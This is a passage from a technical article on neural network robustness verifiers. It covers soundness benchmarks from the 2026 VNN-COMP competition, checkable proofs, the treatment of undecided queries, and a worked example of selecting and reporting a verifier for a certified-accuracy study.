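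Every counterexample on this benchmark therefore lies at the edge of what the specification allows, so an attack that stops at 0.999 instead of 1 may fail. This probably explains the 14 errors made by SuperSimple, which searches with gradient steps.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed soundnessbench, a benchmark of 60 queries, some of which have counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Its two networks use fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs.

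| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's attack found none of the counterexamples, so they are indeed hard to find with a simple search. No tool received credit for more than 14 proofs. PyRAT and CORA missed most or all of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but they left those instances undecided rather than reporting a proof. This is good evidence that their proofs are sound on networks of this kind.

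Both benchmarks use only the simplest layers, so a bug in the bounds for max pooling, sigmoids or attention would not appear on either. The organisers scored the tools by the usual rule in 2026, but they are considering using the known answers directly in future competitions.

### PyRAT's guarantee and PyRAT's rank

PyRAT protects against rounding errors only when it runs on a CPU, but it took third place in 2026 on a machine with a GPU. That machine also has 32 CPU cores, so PyRAT may have used the CPU for some benchmarks. This protection is most likely to be missing on larger ReLU networks, where PyRAT splits neurons on the GPU and most users would want a fast tool.

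A paper should therefore not cite PyRAT's 2026 rank and its rounding guarantee as if both applied to the same runs. Someone who needs the guarantee has to run PyRAT on a CPU, where it will probably be slower. Its 2025 result, from a machine without a GPU, is a better guide to its CPU speed.

The GPU results can still be correct without the guarantee. PyRAT received credit for 1,586 proofs and 1,093 counterexamples in the 2026 regular track, with no incorrect results. That record may be enough for a study of thousands of test images, but a safety assessment that depends on a few proofs may justify the slower CPU run.

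### A verifier written with an AI assistant

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call Vibecheck "vibe-coded", a term for software that people produce mainly by telling an AI model what they want. Bak describes the process in a July 2026 blog post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding". Developers who work this way may not read every line of the program closely, so users have to rely more on tests.

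The competition was a demanding outside test of Vibecheck's verdicts. In the regular track, Vibecheck returned 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples, with no incorrect results. The organisers recorded no false proofs by Vibecheck on the roughly 1,180 instances where at least one tool found a counterexample. These results include both benchmarks with known answers.

α,β-CROWN also proved at least about 1,750, or 90%, of the properties that Vibecheck proved. This figure is the sum of the smallest possible overlaps on each benchmark, given how many instances each tool proved and how many have no known counterexample. The agreement is strong evidence against frequent errors, but the tools use some of the same methods and could share a mistake.

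Vibecheck's second place therefore shows that a tool written largely by an AI model can be fast and give correct answers on a broad set of published problems, but not that all its code is correct or that it will handle an unusual operator properly. Like all teams, Wehbe and Bak knew the networks in advance and could fix errors that those networks exposed. A user with a different architecture should test Vibecheck, or any verifier written by hand, on that architecture before relying on its proofs.

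### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its unsat verdicts easier to trust by writing out a proof for a separate program to check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for the proof. Ladner and colleagues cite work of this kind on Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The network with neurons P and Q from the earlier section shows how such a proof works. Its margin is 0.1 + r − s, where r = ReLU(x + 0.5) and s = ReLU(x). A counterexample must have a margin of zero or less. The proof splits on Q.

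If x ≤ 0, then s = 0. A counterexample would need 0.1 + r ≤ 0, but every ReLU output satisfies −r ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible.

If x ≥ 0, then s = x. A counterexample would need 0.1 + r − x ≤ 0, and the definition of ReLU gives x + 0.5 − r ≤ 0. Adding these gives 0.6 ≤ 0, which is also impossible.

The proof consists of the split and, for each branch, a multiplier to apply to each inequality before adding them. Here every multiplier is 1. Farkas' lemma, a result from linear programming, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case, that the inequalities follow from the network, and that their sum is impossible. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A bug or rounding error in the verifier may produce a proof that fails the check,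 but a correct checker won't accept a false proof.

The size of a proof grows with the search tree. On one CIFAR-10 network in the study by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN used about 510,000 branches per property on average. If each branch needed 1,000 multipliers of four bytes, the proof of one property would be about 2 GB. The proof must also justify the upper and lower bounds on each neuron's input, because the lines that enclose a ReLU depend on them.

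In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested proof production in Marabou on the small ACAS Xu networks. They reported that it succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time. That result doesn't carry over to large image classifiers, where the search trees can be far bigger. Neither the α,β-CROWN team nor the Vibecheck developers mention checkable proofs in their 2026 competition descriptions. α,β-CROWN already computes multipliers and slopes that could form part of such a proof, but a complete proof would also have to record how the tool bounded every neuron.

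The VNN-COMP organisers name mandatory proofs for unsat verdicts as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would remove most of the need to trust the verifier's code. They would not help a user who exported the wrong network or wrote the wrong query. They would also normally apply to the network evaluated in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed program.

### Checks to run now

Most users won't have checkable proofs for some time. The simplest check is to confirm that each counterexample lies inside the box, then run it through both ONNX Runtime and the deployed program. If the two predict different classes, the input is a borderline case, and a paper should count it separately.

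The user can check an unsat verdict by running a strong adversarial attack on the same inputs. A single valid counterexample proves that the verdict was wrong. The attack should come from different software, because an error in how the verifier interprets a layer may also affect its own attack.

ACT's developers use a related check inside their tool. They run the network on sampled inputs and test whether its internal values stay within the bounds the verifier computed. If a value falls outside its bounds by more than rounding error, the bounds are unsound, even if the final verdict is right. The check requires access to the verifier's internal bounds, which some tools don't provide.

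The user can also run the known-answer benchmarks on their own installation. The time limits add up to 2.8 hours for sat_relu and 2.5 hours for soundnessbench, but a fast tool needs much less. This would expose errors caused by their particular GPU, driver or library version, which can't be found from the organisers' results.

Small rounding differences call for a safety buffer, so the user asks whether the margin exceeds a small number τ rather than zero. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this condition directly. With an older tool, the user can copy the network, subtract τ from the last-layer bias of the correct class, and run the original query on the copy. If the margins of the deployed program and the ONNX file differ by at most 0.00002 on the inputs used to check the export, τ = 0.0001 is five times the largest observed difference. This is not a proof, because the difference could be larger at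 an untested input, but it prevents the network from passing when its smallest margin is barely above zero.

α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic as well as 32-bit, which gives another way to examine close calls. A proof that disappears at the higher precision needs investigation. The cause may be a rounding error, or the slower run may simply have reached its time limit.

A second verifier is useful even when it adds no new verdicts, because it can recheck a random sample of the main tool's proofs. If it confirms 300 of them and contradicts none, the share of proofs it would contradict is probably below 1%, by the statistical rule of three. The sample should include proofs that took the main tool a long time, because easy queries may never reach the code for splitting and cuts.

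## Choosing a verifier for a robustness study and reporting the choice

Researchers often justify their choice of verifier in one sentence. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, chose α,β-CROWN for its "clear superiority over other verifiers in the past few years", citing its VNN-COMP wins from 2021 to 2025. But a study's results also depend on the time limit and on how it counts queries the verifier leaves undecided.

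### A sample of published choices

Reputation is a common reason for choosing a verifier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for small parts of a network that reproduce the whole network's behaviour, calls α,β-CROWN "the current leading verifier". In their study of certified training (training that makes networks easier to certify), Kaulen and colleagues call α,β-CROWN state of the art and cite two works in support. One is the journal version of König's comparison, in which α,β-CROWN led on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, one of the two main datasets in the training study.

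Other researchers had more specific needs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a complete method because it allows a faithful comparison of two networks. They built BaVerLy, which uses mixed-integer programming to verify similar images together. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a tool for verifying robustness to attacks that change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) compares several verifiers, and *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to bound the outputs of neural controllers.

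The table adds two studies whose authors or benchmarks appeared earlier. It covers only a sample of studies, and the work on controllers isn't about local robustness.

| Work | Tool | Reason for the choice | Time limit per query | Undecided queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Cao | α,β-CROWN | Competition wins | 300 s | Count as not certified |
| Kaulen and colleagues, certified training | α,β-CROWN | State of the art | 1,000 s; 300 s in some extra experiments | Count as not certified |
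| Challenging Certified Training benchmark, in Ladner and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | State of the art | 1,000 s | Separate share |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | α,β-CROWN | Leading verifier | 45 s of branch and bound | Left out of the robustness figures; rate given |
| De Palma and colleagues | α,β-CROWN as implemented in the OVAL framework | Access to the search (inferred) | A limit on each query | Separate "unknown" set |
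| *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT | Comparison of tools | Stated with the results | "Timeout" or "unknown" |
| *Toward AI Trustworthiness* | α,β-CROWN | Proved output bounds | Chosen by the user | Third answer, "unknown" |
| Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen | BaVerLy (their own) | Completeness | Comparison by total time | The method aims to settle every input |
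| *FocusBranch* | FocusBranch (their own) | A different kind of perturbation | 1,800 s; 3,600 s for the largest network | Share verified |

Seven of the nine used α,β-CROWN in some form, and four of those chose it for its rank or reputation. Yet their time limits range from 45 to 1,000 seconds. A short limit can make sense when one result requires many queries. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, finding one provably robust part of a CIFAR-10 network took almost 50 minutes on average.

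Le and Cao took their five-minute limit from the VNN-COMP 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, where the number of instances solved by α,β-CROWN levels off after about five minutes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many competition instances have shorter limits, such as 100 seconds on cifar100. The curve would level off even if longer runs could have settled many more of those instances.

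### How undecided queries change the result

The treatment of undecided queries can affect the robust accuracy a study reports. In the runs behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (4.99%), even with 1,000 seconds for each. Let c be the certified share of a network's test images and u the undecided share. Counting undecided images as not robust gives c, the lowest possible robust accuracy. Counting them as robust gives c + u, the highest. Leaving them out gives c/(1 − u). The last three columns below apply these treatments to the figures in Ladner and colleagues.

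| Dataset, ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Undecided | Counted as not robust | Left out | Counted as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 6.58% | 66.04% | 70.69% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 14.33% | 60.28% | 70.36% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 1.34% | 35.49% | 35.97% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 1.32% | 34.60% | 35.06% | 35.92% |
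| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 2.36% | 27.81% | 28.48% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 4.01% | 28.35% | 29.53% | 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, which CIFAR-10 network looks better depends on how the study treats undecided images. CNN-7 leads by almost six percentage points if they count as not robust. The two networks are nearly level if the study leaves them out, and the wide network leads by two points if they count as robust. Only counting them as not robust gives a share that the verifier has proved. Leaving them out means assuming, with no support from the data, that they are robust as often as the settled images, which include every misclassified one.

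The wide network classified 85.37% of the images correctly. Subtracting the 60.28% proved robust and the 14.33% undecided leaves 10.76% with a counterexample. More than half of the correctly classified images without a proof were therefore undecided, but a reader who sees only "60.28% certified" could easily take all of these images for failures of the network.

These 2,994 undecided queries would also take about 832 machine-hours if run one after another. The wide network's 1,433 timeouts account for about 398 of those hours.

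In other kinds of study, an undecided query can affect the queries that follow. De Palma and colleagues use a verifier to find which input features can change a prediction. In a small example with nine features, a standard method treated two timeouts as counterexamples and stopped changing those features in later queries. Their method marked the first timeout as unknown and kept changing that feature. With this larger search region, the verifier found counterexamples for two other features, one of which the standard method had found irrelevant.

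### Variation between training runs

Even when a verifier settles every query, its results apply only to the trained network it checked. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. The networks' test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of 100 images that α,β-CROWN proved robust at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. On a task of recognising frost in images of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

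Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers on improving certified robustness and found that none gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement in those papers was 9.85 points, so Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

That conclusion is too strong, because the variation depends on how the networks were trained. Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas several of the surveyed papers propose certified training. One of them introduced SABR, whose largest improvement was 7.26 points. Kaulen and colleagues trained networks with SABR and other certified-training methods, using three seeds each, and found a maximum standard deviation of about 0.5 points. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, reports a certified accuracy of 98.25% with a standard deviation of 0.03 points for interval-based training on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

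The choice of radius also matters. In Le and Cao's MNIST experiment, the average certified share fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A seed that shrinks the network's safe radii by 0.001 could therefore reduce the certified share by about one standard deviation. Some of the variation may come from the verifier, which can time out more often on a network with more unstable neurons even if that network is no less robust.

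Networks with ordinary training still need several seeds. Running these may also be a better use of computing time than running a second verifier, since α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck differed by only two proofs on the 200 cifar100 instances of VNN-COMP 2026.

### A worked selection

Suppose a group has trained a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier in PyTorch, using certified training. The network has ReLUs and batch normalisation, and the group wants to know its certified accuracy. All results in this example are invented, so they are not evidence about the tools.

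The group first writes down the query. It will test 1,000 randomly chosen images at ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and perturbed values kept in that range. The network must give the true label, and a tie counts as a violation. With 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error on any share is at most about three percentage points. With 100, it would be up to ten points, too wide for most comparisons between networks.

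Next, the group checks completeness and support. All the layers allow a complete method. α,β-CROWN accepts PyTorch models and has a completeness proof for neuron splitting. PyRAT, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT remain candidates, though their completeness is less well documented. The group has an academic Gurobi licence. It does not have MATLAB, so it rules out NNV and CORA.

Certified accuracy counts only proofs, so the group compares proofs on the two most similar competition benchmarks, cifar100 and certified training. α,β-CROWN comes first on both and Vibecheck second. The certified-training instances were selected based on α,β-CROWN's running times, so the group decides to try both tools on its network.

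Before the pilot, the group settles the easy images. Of the 1,000 images, the network misclassifies 160, an attack finds counterexamples for 120, and CROWN proves 480 robust. The group draws its 50 pilot images at random from the remaining 240, because most of the others would take almost no time and reveal little about the tools. Both tools run on the same GPU for up to 1,000 seconds per image, so the pilot takes at most about 14 hours per tool.

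The group checks for runs that failed within seconds before it counts successes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave verifiers 900 seconds per instance. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts were timeouts, but almost a third came within the first seconds, and the paper attributes these to verifiers rejecting the instance. An "unknown" after two seconds in the pilot would suggest an unsupported layer or a memory problem, which the group should fix before judging the tool.

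These are the pilot's results once no such failures remained. The last two columns are estimates for running α,β-CROWN on all 240 images.

| Limit per image | Settled by α,β-CROWN (of 50) | Settled by Vibecheck (of 50) | Expected undecided (of 240) | Hours spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15 | 13 | 168 | 0.5 |
| 100 s | 28 | 26 | 106 | 2.9 |
| 300 s | 32 | 29 | 86 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 s | 34 | 31 | 77 | 21.3 |

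Within 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN alone settles four images and Vibecheck alone settles one. If the tools were equally likely to be the one that settles each of those five images, a split at least this uneven would happen 38% of the time, so the pilot doesn't show that α,β-CROWN is better on this network. The group still chooses it because of its completeness proof and competition results.

Raising the limit from 300 to 1,000 seconds would settle about ten more images, but those still undecided would take 14 more hours. The group therefore fixes the limit at 300 seconds before the full run. A comparison with another network would need the same limit for both, and even then, Kaulen and colleagues warn that a short limit can favour smaller networks. To compare its result with one published at 1,000 seconds, the group should use that limit instead.

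In the full run, α,β-CROWN proves 138 of the 240 images robust, finds counterexamples for 16 and leaves 86 undecided. Adding the results of the easy steps gives:

- 61.8% proved robust
- 13.6% with a counterexample
- 8.6% undecided
- 16.0% misclassified

The robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is between 61.8% and 70.4%. Including sampling error at each end gives a range of roughly 59% to 73% for the wider image population.

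To check the verdicts, the group runs all 136 counterexamples through the original PyTorch model and attacks the proved images with separate software. It also checks 100 of the proofs with Vibecheck, including both fast and slow ones because nearly all of the incorrect verdicts in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* came within the first few seconds. Vibecheck confirms 93, times out on seven and contradicts none. By the rule of three, it would probably contradict fewer than about 3% of the proofs it can settle.

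The group could also run Vibecheck on the 86 undecided images. In the pilot, Vibecheck settled one of the 18 images that α,β-CROWN left undecided at 300 seconds, so it would probably settle about five of the 86. Those verdicts could change the result by at most half a percentage point, so the group decides against the extra run.

### What the usual rule leaves out

Many users could shorten this procedure to taking the top-ranked complete verifier that supports the framework. This rule leads to the same tool for the network above but works less well for some other studies.

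The rule excludes incomplete methods, although they can be enough for ranking networks at a large radius. Kaulen and colleagues compared certified accuracies from fast incomplete bounds with those from α,β-CROWN, using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when both methods rank the networks in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for each of four training methods was between 0.84 and 1 at ε = 8/255, and between 0.33 and 0.85 at ε = 2/255. Each value is based on only 8 to 13 networks, but published accuracies show the same difference between the two radii. For networks trained with MTL-IBP, complete verification raised certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24% at the smaller radius, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at the larger one.

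The rule also omits probabilistic methods such as randomised smoothing, which is worth considering when a network is too large for complete verification and the team is willing to deploy the voting classifier. The omission doesn't matter for a study that needs proofs about the original network.

A different norm may require a different tool. *FocusBranch* works with the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change. If an attacker can change any three pixels of a 28 × 28 greyscale image to any value, the allowed inputs form about 80 million boxes, one for each choice of three pixels. A tool for the ℓ∞ norm handles one box at a time, so running it on all of these boxes would be impractical. *FocusBranch* verified 99.8% of its candidate instances with three changed pixels and 86.6% with five.

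An ℓ∞ proof can still help with the ℓ2 norm, which measures ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ2 ball of radius r fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so a proof for the ℓ∞ ball also covers the ℓ2 ball. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are √3,072, or about 55, times as far from the centre as the surface of the ℓ2 ball. The tool may therefore fail to find a proof because of inputs outside the ℓ2 ball.

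On networks with sigmoids or attention, even the top-ranked tool may not be complete, so soundness and the number of proofs on similar networks are better criteria for choosing one. On very large ReLU networks, a complete tool may time out on most queries. De Palma and colleagues still found useful counterexamples on networks with hundreds of thousands of activations by keeping undecided features separate. For such networks, counterexamples may be more informative than a very low certified accuracy.

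The rule also leaves out tools that didn't compete, such as BaVerLy, which may suit a study that tests many images on one small network. BaVerLy analyses each image separately through the early layers, then verifies a group together from an intermediate layer onward. If the joint proof fails, it separates one suspect image and continues with the rest. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that this was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying images one by one, and in the best case reduced the time from 24 hours to six. This comparison doesn't show whether BaVerLy is faster than a leading GPU tool.

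Older tools matter when a study compares its results with published ones. Earlier work on certified training used the verifiers OVAL or MN-BaB, while Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, so part of any gain in certified accuracy over the older results could come from the verifier. To test their training code, they retrained networks with published settings and got similar results, but they evaluated those networks with CROWN, so the test doesn't measure the effect of changing the complete verifier. Running one verifier on both the old and new networks would separate the verifier's effect from that of the networks.

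### A reporting checklist

Two studies in the sample show how much detail is useful. Kaulen and colleagues kept α,β-CROWN's standard configuration so that tuning wouldn't favour one training method. They also report the GPU model, CPU cores, memory and batch sizes, which ranged from 16 on TinyImageNet to 1,024 on the smaller CIFAR-10 networks. Le and Cao wanted to match a competition machine but had no V100 GPU, so they used a quarter of an H100 with similar arithmetic speed. They also found that the competition script for α,β-CROWN used only one CPU core, so they limited their own runs to one. Without these details, another group couldn't tell whether a difference in timeouts came from the network or the machine.

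A file with the verdict and running time for each image is also worth publishing. Readers can then estimate the certified accuracy at any shorter time limit and compare the study with others that used a shorter limit.

| Item | What to state | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Norm, ε, input scale, valid range, label, treatment of ties | ℓ∞, 2/255 on pixels from 0 to 1, true label, ties are violations |
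| Inputs | Number and method of selection | 1,000 random test images |
| Network | Architecture, training method, number of seeds, export path | One certified-training seed; PyTorch model without export |
| Verifier and reason | Name, exact version, external solver, why it suits the study | α,β-CROWN main version with its commit number, and Gurobi; completeness proof, proofs on similar benchmarks, pilot result |
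| Settings | Configuration file, splitting method, batch size, precision, any tuning | Neuron splitting; time limit chosen on 50 of the study's images |
| Hardware | GPU and its memory, CPU cores, RAM, queries run in parallel | One GPU, one query at a time |
| Time limit | Seconds per query, and whether they include start-up and the attack | 300 s for the complete verifier, after the attack and CROWN |
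| Results | Shares proved, refuted, undecided and misclassified; crashes separate from timeouts | 61.8%, 13.6%, 8.6% and 16.0%; no crashes |
| Uncertainty | Range from undecided inputs, sampling error, variation between seeds | 61.8% to 70.4%; about three points of sampling error; seed variation not measured |
| Checks | Counterexamples rerun, proofs rechecked, contradictions found | 136 rerun; 93 of 100 proofs confirmed, seven timeouts, no contradictions |
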